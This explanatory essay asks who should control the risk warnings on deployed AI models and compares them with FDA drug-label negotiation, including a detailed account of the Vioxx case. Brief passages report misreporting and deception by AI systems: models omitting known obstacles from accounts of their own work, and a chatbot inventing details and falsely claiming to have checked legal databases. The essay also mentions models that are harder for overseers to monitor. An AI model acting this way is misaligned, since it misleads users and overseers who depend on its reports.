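# Who should decide what risk warnings accompany deployed AI models

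## What a risk warning on an AI model is, and which decisions lie behind it

Companies that release AI models also publish descriptions of what can go wrong with them. For example, a model that answers health questions can get a dose wrong, and one that writes software can help someone break into a hospital's computers. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, tends to learn of such dangers first and writes most of what others read about them. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build the model into their own services, may pass on, rewrite or drop the developer's text.

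Whether AI developers should keep that much control over the wording is an open question, and people have long asked the same about the makers of other products. In the United States, a drug company drafts the warnings on a prescription drug, but the federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has to approve them. AI has no settled arrangement of this kind. Its warnings appear in three kinds of text, which have different readers and also contain a good deal of material other than warnings.

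### Where AI warnings appear

The longest of these texts is the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes alongside it. A current example is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. It describes what the new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, can do in biology and chemistry, in hacking and in AI research, as well as OpenAI's safeguards. It opens with a short list of highlights, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). One of them is that both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

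The form began much smaller, as a record of one or two pages that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed for every released model. The paper dealt with narrow models, and its two worked examples are a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. The proposal responded to a run of discoveries that commercial systems failed some groups far more than others. Face recognition, for instance, made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which came out only after the systems were in use. A model card would list the model's intended uses, its performance for each group of people, and any caveats. The entry nearest to a warning is "out-of-scope uses", which was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One sample card includes an instruction not to use the model on very short texts.

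Meta widened the idea in 2022 with the system card. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that a model card describes one model, while a system card describes how several models and other parts work together on a task, such as ranking posts. Meta argued that a card for an image classifier alone leaves out much of what matters, because the same classifier can help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts 22 system cards from Meta, mostly about Facebook and Instagram and meant to be readable for ordinary users. OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card" for a long safety report on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. Google mostly says "model card", and Microsoft publishes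 "transparency notes".

The intended reader of a frontier system card is unclear. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would serve nearly everyone, including people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to pursue a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. In comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that an average person could understand, while the Association for Computing Machinery had experts and trained members of the community in mind. Their length probably now makes the cards better suited to specialists. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges skipping parts of it.

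A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on what customers may and may not do with the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has been in force since November 12. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including app users, businesses that build on the model, and those businesses' customers. The demanding rules apply mainly to deployers. For example, if a company uses the model to diagnose a condition, a qualified person must review the result before the patient receives it, and the company must tell the patient that AI produced it.

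The in-product notice is the shortest text and the only one that most users are likely to see. Anthropic requires any consumer chatbot built on its models to tell users they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each session or somewhere in the interface. The other familiar kind of notice warns about accuracy. In February 2024 the chatbot Hugging Chat carried the line "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", which Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* page presents as an example for designers. In 2023 ChatGPT had a similar line about inaccurate information on "people, places, or facts". The programmer Simon Willison called it a massive understatement, because ChatGPT also invented further details to support its first error. In one exchange, it claimed to have double-checked a court case and found it in legal databases that it had no means of searching.

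### Warning, disclosure, restriction, claim

Willison complained about a sentence that was true but left something out. Distinguishing four things that developers publish, often on the same page, helps show what was missing.

- A **warning** is a statement by which its author tells someone of a danger so that they can act on it. On its sign-up screen Hugging Chat listed biased output and misinformation as known problems and told people not to use it where the stakes are high, according to Microsoft. That is a warning, if a blunt one.
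- A **disclosure** is information that the author publishes for anyone. Most of a system card is disclosure.
- A **restriction** is a use that the developer forbids in its rules or blocks in its software.
- A **reassuring claim** is a statement that a danger is small or under control. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* the company writes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". On the launch page for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's level of misaligned behavior, such as deception, "low".

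Reassuring claims belong on the list because readers act on them too, by taking less care. They can also appear in the same passage as other items on the list. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has "strong" safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, which is why Anthropic can offer it to everybody. Organizations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. That passage contains a restriction and a reassuring claim. A careful reader can also infer an unstated danger, since Anthropic evidently would not give everyone the model without the safeguards.

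Suppose page 200 of a system card reports the share of questions about drug interactions that the model got wrong. This is a disclosure, because the developer has been open about the figure and researchers can use it. It does not help someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together, because that person will never open the document. Moving the figure closer to the front would not help much. The health results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begin on page 17, under the name of a benchmark, and a patient is no more likely to find them there or to know what a score means for their question.

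Whether a sentence is a warning depends partly on who reads it. A hospital's software team might read the number on page 200 before buying the model, and so have a pharmacist review its output before it reaches patients. For that team, the number worked as a warning. It seems better to accept this than to treat it as a flaw in the definition, and to ask, for each danger, who needed to know and whether anyone told them in a form they could use.

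A usage policy that bans medical diagnosis without giving a reason is a restriction. Similarly, a "No swimming" sign leaves visitors to guess whether the current is strong, the water is dirty or the landowner just doesn't want them there, and the reason matters to anyone tempted to go in. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, come close to this case. OpenAI forbids customers to build or offer tools that give others tailored advice of the kind that requires a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policy gives no reason for this rule and no information about how often OpenAI's models get such advice wrong.

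The 2025 version of the rule named legal and medical advice as examples. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson, treats that wording as essentially an attempt to limit liability and observes that ChatGPT would still answer medical questions. A ban like this can therefore leave a dangerous use available without explaining the danger. Anthropic explains the danger better, saying that it has extra rules for diagnosis and similar uses because these can affect a person's health, legal rights or livelihood, but it still doesn't explain the model's failings.

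Some of the highlights at the front of OpenAI's cards are closer to real warnings. In one, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra was less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that misbehavior is harder for the people and software overseeing the model to spot. That sentence alerts deployers who rely on such oversight to a danger. The highlight about GPT-6.2 leaving out obstacles is even more useful, because programmers who read it know to check the model's account of its own work, though many programmers may not read system cards.

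### Six decisions behind one text

Different parties can control different parts of the decision about a warning. An agency with power over the wording but no access to the test results could do little more than edit the prose. If an outside tester has full access but no power over the text, the developer can leave out a problem the tester finds. For a typical frontier model, access and authority are currently divided as follows.

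| Decision | Who holds it today |
|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | The developer; outside testers see a part of it |
| Who drafts the text | The developer |
| Who approves the wording | The developer |
| Who can force a later change | Hardly anyone but the developer, short of a court or a legal duty |
| Who checks the text against the evidence | The developer's staff; external reviewers test parts of the model |
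| Who pays if the warning was inadequate | Unsettled; for now mostly the person harmed |

The evidence comes first because the other decisions depend on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An outsider without those tasks cannot rerun the comparison. OpenAI's usage policy also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but permits research and benchmarking, and it does not explain how to distinguish them.

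A developer that drafts the document controls how much to include. NTIA noticed that many developers cited Mitchell and colleagues as their template but published very different amounts of information. Meta broke down the training data of its first Llama model by source, with percentages, but for Llama 2 it said little more than "publicly available sources". NTIA argued that readers of such a document have trouble telling whether the developer withheld the missing information or did not know it.

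The developer also judges how serious the findings are. OpenAI itself determined that the GPT-6.2 models had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its own framework. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar process at Anthropic, where staff gather a great deal of data and the company then decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good. He disputes one about a threshold for AI autonomy, but he can only contest it by writing a blog post. External reviewers such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group METR have more access than he does, and their findings appear in the cards, but testing a model is not the same as auditing its card.

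Developers do correct their cards after publication. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists fixes the company made two days after publication, including corrections to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. Anthropic could make these fixes quickly because it needed nobody's permission. A developer with the same freedom could also leave an error uncorrected or weaken a passage.

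The last row of the table is still changing. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presents disclaimers as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability onto users. Plaintiffs are now testing how well that works. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a suit from the summer of 2026 that accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and of failing to safeguard people who sought health advice. The plaintiff in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* relies on California law. Both suits challenge the advice itself, so a court could make OpenAI pay without ruling on whether its warnings were good enough.

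### Why drug labels are the comparison

The sellers of drugs and AI models know more than anyone else about their products' dangers. The company that applies for a drug's approval, called the sponsor, runs or pays for most of the trials. A patient cannot see a risk of liver damage by looking at a tablet, and a user cannot tell from one fluent answer how often the model gets such answers wrong. People who write about AI documentation have already borrowed from drug regulation. Mitchell and colleagues cited the FDA's 1998 demand for trial results broken down by age, race and gender, and NTIA divides a model's uses into "on-label" and "off-label", where "off-label" means uses that the developer did not intend but could predict. The comparison is imperfect, since the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and people ask a chatbot about anything. But the seller of a drug does not make all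 six decisions alone, and the parties that share them have argued over the wording for decades, partly in public.

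## How a drug label is negotiated between the company and the regulator

A US drug label runs to many pages and is mainly for doctors and pharmacists. It covers what the drug treats, how to dose it and what harm it can do. The FDA's *About Oncology Prescription Drug Labeling* describes four steps for cancer drugs: the company submits a draft, the agency forms a review team, the team examines the data and the draft, and the two sides agree on a final text.

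### From annotated draft to agreed text

The company submits its draft label as part of the application for approval. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires annotations that connect the proposed text to the information in the application. In the textbook chapter *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, RAPS, a professional society for people who handle such applications, says the company sends a PDF with live links from the annotations to the source documents. RAPS advises linking to the specific table or section rather than just the page. If the draft gives the rate of raised liver enzymes as 2% on the drug and 1% on placebo, for example, a reviewer can click through to the table that contains those figures.

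The company chooses what to link to, so a reviewer who only followed the links would find support for what the draft includes but miss what it leaves out. However, the application also contains trial data on individual patients, which lets FDA statisticians rerun the company's analyses and search for harms that the draft omits or plays down. The agency can also ask the company for more data. Once the drug is on the market, the U.S. Code requires the company to keep safety records and let FDA officers inspect and copy them. Reanalysis still cannot reveal harms that nobody measured, and the company designed most of the trials.

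The review team includes doctors, statisticians, toxicologists, pharmacists and chemists, who each comment on the part of the label that covers their field. Clinical reviewers handle most of the warnings, while toxicologists check the descriptions of animal studies. According to RAPS, a separate Labeling Policy Team reviews the label as a piece of communication and checks that different review divisions treat similar drugs consistently.

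The sponsor supplies a second copy of the label, in Word and without the annotations, for the negotiation. The two sides send this file back and forth, marking each proposal and counterproposal in redline, until they agree on everything. According to RAPS, the FDA's comments arrive about four to six weeks before the decision date, which leaves a rather short period for bargaining after many months of review.

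### What each side can threaten

The decision date exists because of a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA. The fees pay for reviewers, and in return the agency works to target dates, typically ten months for a standard application. At the end of the review, the FDA sends either an approval letter or a "complete response letter", as eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* sets out. The second name is misleading, because the letter means that this cycle of review is over and the application is not ready for approval, as the FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug; Complete Response Letter* explains.

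The company then has to resubmit and wait through another cycle. Meanwhile, it earns nothing from the drug and its patents keep running. If only a few sentences in the label are still in dispute, they are probably worth much less to the company than the lost months. This delay is the FDA's main threat, and it grows stronger as the date approaches.

The company can threaten to walk away or to keep arguing. Either would keep the drug from patients, which puts pressure on the FDA when those patients have few other treatments, and the agency also has a target to meet. But carrying out the threat would usually hurt the company first, so before approval it is better off making a good scientific argument, which takes time. RAPS's *Essentials of Healthcare Product Labeling* notes that faster reviews for serious diseases leave even less time for agreement, and recommends that companies work out early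 what they want the label to contain.

Drug companies' lawyers complain that the FDA exploits the approval deadline. Livornese, Clissold and Torrente (2021), in *When FDA Makes You An Offer You Can’t Refuse*, describe review divisions that send their first edits shortly before the decision date, or send most of them on time but hold back the edits to key sections. The company can accept the changes and get its approval, or ask for a discussion and probably receive a complete response letter. Many companies accept, and they can't appeal afterwards because the FDA treats the edits as voluntary. The edits often come with "no explanation for the division's changes", or with only an assertion that some phrase is misleading. The three lawyers' clients suspect that the edits with the weakest justification come latest.

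The FDA's handbook supports part of this complaint. Livornese and colleagues report that the agency intends to return draft comments, with explanations of major changes, at month 8.25 of a ten-month review. That would leave about seven and a half weeks, so comments that arrive four to six weeks before the review ends, which RAPS calls usual, are already late. However, the lawyers rely on what clients have told them, give no count of cases, and don't separate disputes about warnings from other disputes, such as how to describe a benefit. Some of these last-minute edits may well have been improvements. But when the FDA gives no reasons, the company can't tell a well-founded edit from a mistake, and it has no time to correct any mistake it finds.

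### Where a risk goes in the label

The company and the regulator can agree that a risk belongs in the label but disagree about which section it should go in. The sections follow a fixed order. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a summary called Highlights comes first, followed by the full text. Four sections deal mainly with harm, and section 201.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets a different test for each.

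| Section | What belongs there | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Serious risks, particularly of death or serious injury, that the FDA wants in a box | "Ordinarily" clinical data, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough |
| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | "Known hazards and not theoretical possibilities" |
| Warnings and precautions | Clinically significant harms, and what to do about them | "Reasonable evidence of a causal association" |
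| Adverse reactions | The drug's overall record of unwanted effects | "Some basis to believe there is a causal relationship" |

A more prominent warning doesn't always require stronger evidence. Whether a warning is boxed depends on how serious the harm is, so a grave danger seen only in animals can appear in a box, while a mild headache stays in the list of adverse reactions however many trials confirm it. The test for contraindications is stricter in one respect. For example, a company may not list a severe allergy to the drug as a contraindication unless someone has shown that the drug causes one.

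Under the rule, the causal link for warnings and precautions "need not have been definitely established". This lower standard allows a warning to appear while there is still some doubt, which is important for rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably not include any cases, and definite proof might come only after many more people had been harmed.

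But it also gives the two sides something to argue about. If doctors report six cases of liver failure in the first year of sales, the company might answer that several of these patients were taking other drugs that damage the liver, and suggest listing the cases in the adverse reactions section, among reports from ordinary use. An FDA reviewer might see reasonable evidence of a link and want a warning that advises monthly liver function tests. Both labels would mention liver failure, but a busy doctor is much more likely to notice the second, partly because Highlights has to summarize the most clinically significant warnings. Highlights also includes any boxed warning, in no more than 20 lines.

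The label must usually give the rate of each reaction in the trials next to the rate on placebo or another comparator, so readers can see what the drug adds. A company that makes a substantive change to certain sections, including the three most prominent risk sections, must also list the change in Highlights for at least a year.

### Changing the label after approval

Companies often revise labels because new harms emerge after approval, when a drug reaches a much wider range of patients than the trials included. The procedure depends on whether the revision strengthens or weakens the warnings.

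eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application) lets a company with newly acquired information "add or strengthen" a contraindication, warning, precaution or adverse reaction by sending the FDA a notice called a supplement. The company can start using the new label as soon as the agency receives the notice, but the FDA reviews the change afterwards and can still reject it. The same process covers dosing instructions that make the drug safer to use and the deletion of unsupported claims that the drug works. Most other wording changes need approval first, but minor ones such as editorial corrections do not.

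A company that learns of new liver injuries can, in principle, have a stronger warning out within a week. If it comes to believe that an existing liver warning exaggerates the danger, it has to submit its evidence to the FDA and keep the old warning in place until the agency agrees, so it can't quietly drop a warning that is hurting sales.

This asymmetry seems sensible if a missing warning usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. But unnecessary warnings can put doctors off a useful drug or obscure the warnings that matter, and a company worried about lawsuits might add many of them. The FDA restricted the immediate route partly for these reasons. A rule published in the Federal Register (2008) clarified that companies may use it only for newly acquired information, and only when there is sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm. New analyses of old data can count as new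 information.

A company also needs FDA approval before it changes the substance of Highlights, the most prominent text in the label. A boxed warning has to be summarized there, so a company can't add one on its own, even if its new data are alarming. The immediate route works best for text further back in the label, where fewer doctors will see it.

A company sometimes has to use the route. Section 201.57 requires it to revise the label as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a clinically significant hazard, without waiting for the FDA to ask. Courts have had to decide how far this duty exposes companies to failure-to-warn claims.

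### Negotiating without the power to order a change

Before approval, the FDA can keep a drug off the market if the company won't agree to the label. After approval, the agency has less leverage, because the company can keep selling the drug with the old label while they argue. Before 2007, if a company refused to change a label, the agency could try to withdraw the approval or take the company to court, but these were drastic measures for a dispute about wording.

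KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* reports that Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee on March 1, 2005 that once a drug was on sale, the agency could not tell a company "This is how your label has to look". She said it had to negotiate the wording and placement. Her example was the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, negotiated with the FDA from February 2001 to April 2002. Senator Patty Murray asked whether Merck had turned down the FDA's first proposals. Kweder replied, "They rejected many of our proposals", and added that the FDA had rejected many of Merck's, according to The New York Times' *F.D.A. Official Admits ‘Lapses’ on Vioxx* (2005).

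It is unclear from the hearings how common such disputes were. Kweder also said that negotiating the wording usually posed no problem, according to The New York Sun's *FDA Wants the Power To Write Warning Labels for Drugs*. California Healthline's *Top FDA Official Testifies That Agency Requires No New Authority* reports that two days later Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's acting deputy commissioner for operations, told the same committee that the agency needed no new authority. In a joint written statement, printed in the Senate HELP Committee's *FDA's Drug Approval Process* (2005), the two officials said that the FDA "may ask" a manufacturer to revise a label.

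Their positions can be reconciled. If nearly every company agrees when asked, an official can reasonably feel that asking is enough, even though one company in a serious case can hold out for fourteen months. The FDA's later account in the Federal Register (2013) is closer to Kweder's. The agency recalled that companies mostly responded by negotiating, that the talks "were often protracted", and that it had few tools to end them. Senator Edward Kennedy had already asked at the 2005 hearing for clear authority to require a new label.

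### The power Congress added in 2007

Congress granted that authority in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The provision, section 505(o)(4), applies when the FDA learns of new information, generally about a serious risk, that it decides should be in the label. The U.S. Code sets the following timetable.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The FDA notifies the company | "Promptly" |
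| The company proposes new text, or explains why it sees no need for a change | 30 days from the notice |
| The two sides discuss the change, if the FDA disagrees with the response | Up to 30 days from the response, unless the FDA extends the talks |
| The FDA may order a change | Within 15 days of the end of the talks |
| The company may appeal | Within 5 days of receiving the order |
| The company submits the ordered text | Within 15 days of the order |

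If the FDA grants no extension and the company doesn't appeal, the process takes at most 90 days from the notice. The agency can shorten the steps further to protect public health. However, the 90 days start only after the FDA has decided that the label should change. The statute sets no number of days for the earlier stage, in which the agency collects reports and determines whether the drug caused the problems, and that stage can easily be the longest.

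The new procedure also changes who writes the first version. In *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guide for companies, the FDA plans to include its own proposed text in the notice, which the company then edits. The FDA recommends that the company return a marked-up copy with an explanation for each counterproposal. If the FDA issues an order, it briefly explains why the company's version was inadequate. If Livornese and colleagues are right, companies often don't get such reasons before the first approval.

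A company that neither obeys a labeling order nor appeals it in time cannot legally ship the drug. It also faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation and up to $1 million in a single proceeding. The maker of a best-selling drug could easily pay such a fine, so the ban on shipping is the more serious penalty.

The FDA expects to issue few orders, and it has issued few. Its *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists 70 letters from July 2008 to March 2026, only six of them since the start of 2018. Fifty-two of the letters went to holders of generic approvals, often for old drugs such as codeine combinations. Some of these companies may not have resisted, since failing to answer the notice within 30 days is enough to bring an order. The list also includes a few large companies, such as Amgen, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi.

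The number of orders may be small because the threat of one is enough. The FDA still uses the power, as it did for the July 2025 changes to opioid labels covered in DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, and companies that know an order is coming have little reason to hold out. The agency may also settle for wording that companies will accept. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but we can't tell from the number of orders how much each contributes.

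### The European procedure

The European Union also starts from the company's draft but divides the decisions differently. For most new medicines, the company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where assessors from two national regulators lead the review. They send questions at fixed points in a timetable of up to 210 days, which pauses while the company prepares its answers. A scientific committee then recommends a text, and the European Commission makes the binding decision. After approval, a separate safety committee examines new signs of harm and can recommend exact wording for companies to add. EMA publishes these recommendations, so outsiders can often see what the regulator asked for as well as the final label. In an emergency, a company can provisionally restrict the use of its own drug. It must tell the authorities at once, and the restriction stands if they don't object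 within 24 hours.

### What the public can see

The final label is easy to find because the U.S. Code requires the FDA to post it within 21 days of approving the drug or a later change to the label. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency must also publish an "action package" within 30 days of approval. For other drugs, it must do so only after the third request under the Freedom of Information Act.

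The package includes the label the company submitted, the FDA's review documents, and a summary review that notes critical issues and "disagreements with the applicant" and how the two sides resolved them. Neither managers nor the reviewer may alter a scientific review once it is final. In principle, anyone can compare the company's proposed warnings with the approved ones and read the FDA's account of the difference.

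The packages may not include every redline, because the FDA can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and an FDA staff manual provides for the release of "certain" communications. They may also come late. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained of delays in its *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval* and asked the agency to commit to posting packages within three months. Outsiders used to learn even less about drugs the FDA turned down, but in 2025 the agency began publishing complete response letters.

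Negotiations after approval are harder to follow. The FDA posts every order and the letters approving new text, but not notices about a single company's drug, which it treats as confidential commercial information. Suppose the agency proposes a blunt warning about liver failure, the company objects, and they settle on something milder within the 30 days. The public sees the milder warning and the approval letter, but not the text the FDA first wanted or the company's reasons for resisting it. Those documents usually become public only if patients sue and a court makes the company hand over its files.

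## How companies have softened drug warnings

The negotiation over Vioxx's label is one of the few that outsiders can follow in detail. Merck withdrew the painkiller in September 2004, and Congress and patients' lawyers obtained thousands of pages of its internal files. In them, Merck's staff worry about heart attacks, complain about the label the FDA wanted and plan how to reassure doctors. Companies also resist warnings because they doubt the danger, and sometimes they are right, so a mild warning is not necessarily dishonest.

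### Telling softening from honest disagreement

Softening a warning means making it weaker, later, less visible or less complete than the author's evidence at the time supports. Later research doesn't change whether a warning was softened. A company that describes a risk mildly because its trials found a mild risk hasn't softened the warning, even if later research proves it wrong. Hiding a worrying result is still softening if the worry turns out to be a false alarm.

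Suppose a company tests a sleeping pill and finds that one patient in ten fails a driving test the next morning, but the label mentions only that some patients may feel drowsy. Four questions help decide whether the company softened the warning.

- What did the author know? If the driving results arrived after the company wrote the label, the sentence was merely out of date, and the question becomes how quickly the company changed it.
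- What did the text say, and where? The company can truthfully claim that the label "mentions" drowsiness, so the exact words and their position matter.
- Who asked for the difference? If an early draft warned against driving and someone deleted the sentence, it matters whether that person was a statistician, the head of sales or an official at the FDA.
- What reason did they give at the time? "The trial used twice the normal dose" is a reason that other scientists can check. "This will cost us sales" is no reason to doubt the result. An explanation that first appears in court years later deserves less weight than one in the original correspondence.

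The answers may conflict. A sales manager who wants the sentence removed for bad reasons may still be right that the dose was too high. What the company knew and what it wrote therefore matter most. The requests and the reasons for them help mainly when the evidence allowed more than one reading.

The company could soften this warning by at least five routes:

- placement, by putting the driving result in the long list of adverse reactions, where few doctors will see it;
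- wording, by writing "drowsiness" when the trial measured unfitness to drive;
- delay, by keeping the old label in use while it argues about the new one;
- omitted evidence, by leaving the driving trial out of the label or never sending it to the regulator;
- a reassuring claim set beside the warning, such as a line about patients waking refreshed.

None of these requires a false sentence, which is partly why softening is hard to prove.

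### Vioxx: the trial and the naproxen explanation

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause stomach bleeding. Vioxx relieved pain no better, and its selling point was that it might cause less of this harm. A risk to the heart would therefore have undercut the main reason for taking it.

There was a hint that Vioxx might raise cardiovascular risk before the FDA approved it in May 1999. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, described the evidence in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). In six-week trials, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. An FDA reviewer noticed the difference and wrote that only a larger database could settle whether the drug raised the risk.

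The larger trial was VIGOR, which Merck designed to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It enrolled about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the usual maximum for long-term use, and half took naproxen. Psaty gave these rates per 100 patients treated for a year:

| Outcome | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Serious stomach and upper-gut events | 2.1 | 4.5 |
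| Heart attacks | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths together | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Vioxx did protect the stomach, but patients taking it had heart attacks at about five times the rate of patients taking naproxen. That works out to roughly 20 heart attacks against 4 over the average patient's eight months or so in the trial. Psaty calculated that if 1,000 patients like those in the trial took Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen, they would have 24 fewer stomach events, about eight of them severe, and six more heart attacks.

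VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen rather than a placebo, because Merck and the FDA thought it wrong to leave people with rheumatoid arthritis in pain for months. The trial alone couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck settled on the second explanation. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping blood cells called platelets from clumping, and naproxen has a similar effect when people take it twice a day, as they did in VIGOR. Merck also looked at two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems and found no difference in heart attacks between Vioxx and placebo.

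This was a real scientific argument, but it fit the numbers badly. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to lower the rate from 0.74 to 0.15. Merck's own scientists had assumed in 1996 that aspirin prevents 25% to 30%, and even a 30% reduction would have lowered the rate only to about 0.52. The naproxen group had just four heart attacks, so chance could have exaggerated the gap, and naproxen may have helped a little. Still, it seems unlikely that naproxen explained the whole gap, and FDA reviewers did not accept that it did.

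Edward Scolnick, president of Merck Research Laboratories until 2002, also had doubts about Vioxx. Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) covers a trial in which jurors saw his e-mails. In April 2000 he told a colleague that he was in "minor agony" over whether the drug was causing heart attacks and strokes. He proposed giving 10,000 patients Vioxx and another 10,000 Tylenol, and wrote, "We will not know for sure what is going on" without such a study. Scolnick testified that his team rejected the idea because years of Tylenol could damage patients' kidneys.

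That objection was medical, but there may also have been a commercial one. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had given lectures sponsored by Merck, told the Senate Finance Committee about a slide, previously reported by The New York Times, that was prepared for Merck's senior executives. The slide concerned a possible study of heart risk and included the line "At present, there is no compelling marketing need for such a study". Merck never ran a trial devoted to heart risk, but monitored heart problems in trials it was running for other purposes.

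One of those trials, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. It compared 25 mg a day, an ordinary dose, with placebo. In 2004 it found 1.08 heart attacks and strokes per 100 patients a year on Vioxx, against 0.48 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug within a week of receiving the data. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, still said at the hearing that naproxen explained the VIGOR result.

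### Vioxx: two years to a new label

Merck issued a press release about the VIGOR trial in March 2000, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results that November. But the label did not change until April 11, 2002.

Writers on the case put the delay at either 14 or 22 months, depending on which event they count from. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the 2004 hearing, used both figures in his opening statement.

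| Event | Date | Months until the new label |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR ends | March 2000 | 25 |
| Merck gives the FDA the findings | June 2000 | 22 |
| FDA advisers meet to discuss them | February 2001 | 14 |
| The label changes | April 2002 | 0 |

The 14 months cover the negotiation after the advisers met, so they are the better measure of how long the two sides argued. The 22 months also include the FDA's first review, so they better measure how long doctors went without the information after the FDA had it. Gilhooley (2007) writes in *Vioxx's History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing* that the FDA received the results in March 2000, and Gilmartin also testified that Merck sent them promptly that month. Merck probably sent preliminary results in March and the full findings in June.

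During the delay, the FDA could only negotiate, and Kweder recalled that each side turned down many of the other's proposals. E-mails shown in court suggest that Merck's research chief, Scolnick, resented the whole process. After Merck's presentation to the advisers in February 2001, he congratulated his team on making the FDA's side look like "grade D high school students". When a colleague called the agency's proposed warning "ugly", he replied, "It is ugly cubed. They are bastards." According to Insurance Journal, Scolnick testified that he regretted the words, which reflected his frustration with the FDA.

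Merck responded to the charge of stalling by saying that it had proposed the new label itself and asked the FDA for a faster review. Gilmartin added that the agency kept requesting more data, which Merck supplied. Kweder partly supported him at the 2004 hearing, saying that the change took much longer than the usual few months, but that the FDA was collecting more data in the meantime and Merck had acted responsibly.

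Merck's reply is compatible with the e-mails. The label Merck wanted included VIGOR's finding that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, so the company had good reason to want it approved quickly. It could press for speed on the label as a whole and still fight over the paragraph on heart attacks. Companies could already strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, so Merck could also have tried to add a caution about the heart while the rest of the label was under review.

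### Vioxx: the final text

The new label described VIGOR and reported that patients on Vioxx had more serious cardiovascular events than those on naproxen. It advised caution in patients with a history of ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, and recommended against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. This was a substantial addition, so it is wrong to say that Merck kept the heart attacks out of the label.

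But the information went under "Precautions", which was then separate from the more serious "Warnings" section. Singh testified that the FDA's cardiology reviewer had recommended "Warnings". Kweder answered that it was hard to say which section a risk belonged in, and that the agency was about to merge the two, as it later did. Her answer is partly convincing, but if the difference was so slight, it is unclear why the FDA did not insist on the stronger section.

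A boxed warning on Vioxx would have mattered more. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist who had studied the drug, believed a box would have ended Merck's advertising to consumers, on which the company spent at least $100 million a year. He may have overstated the effect, since Gilhooley notes that Pfizer later advertised its rival drug Celebrex with a boxed warning. But a television commercial is presumably worth less to the company if it has to mention a boxed warning about heart attacks.

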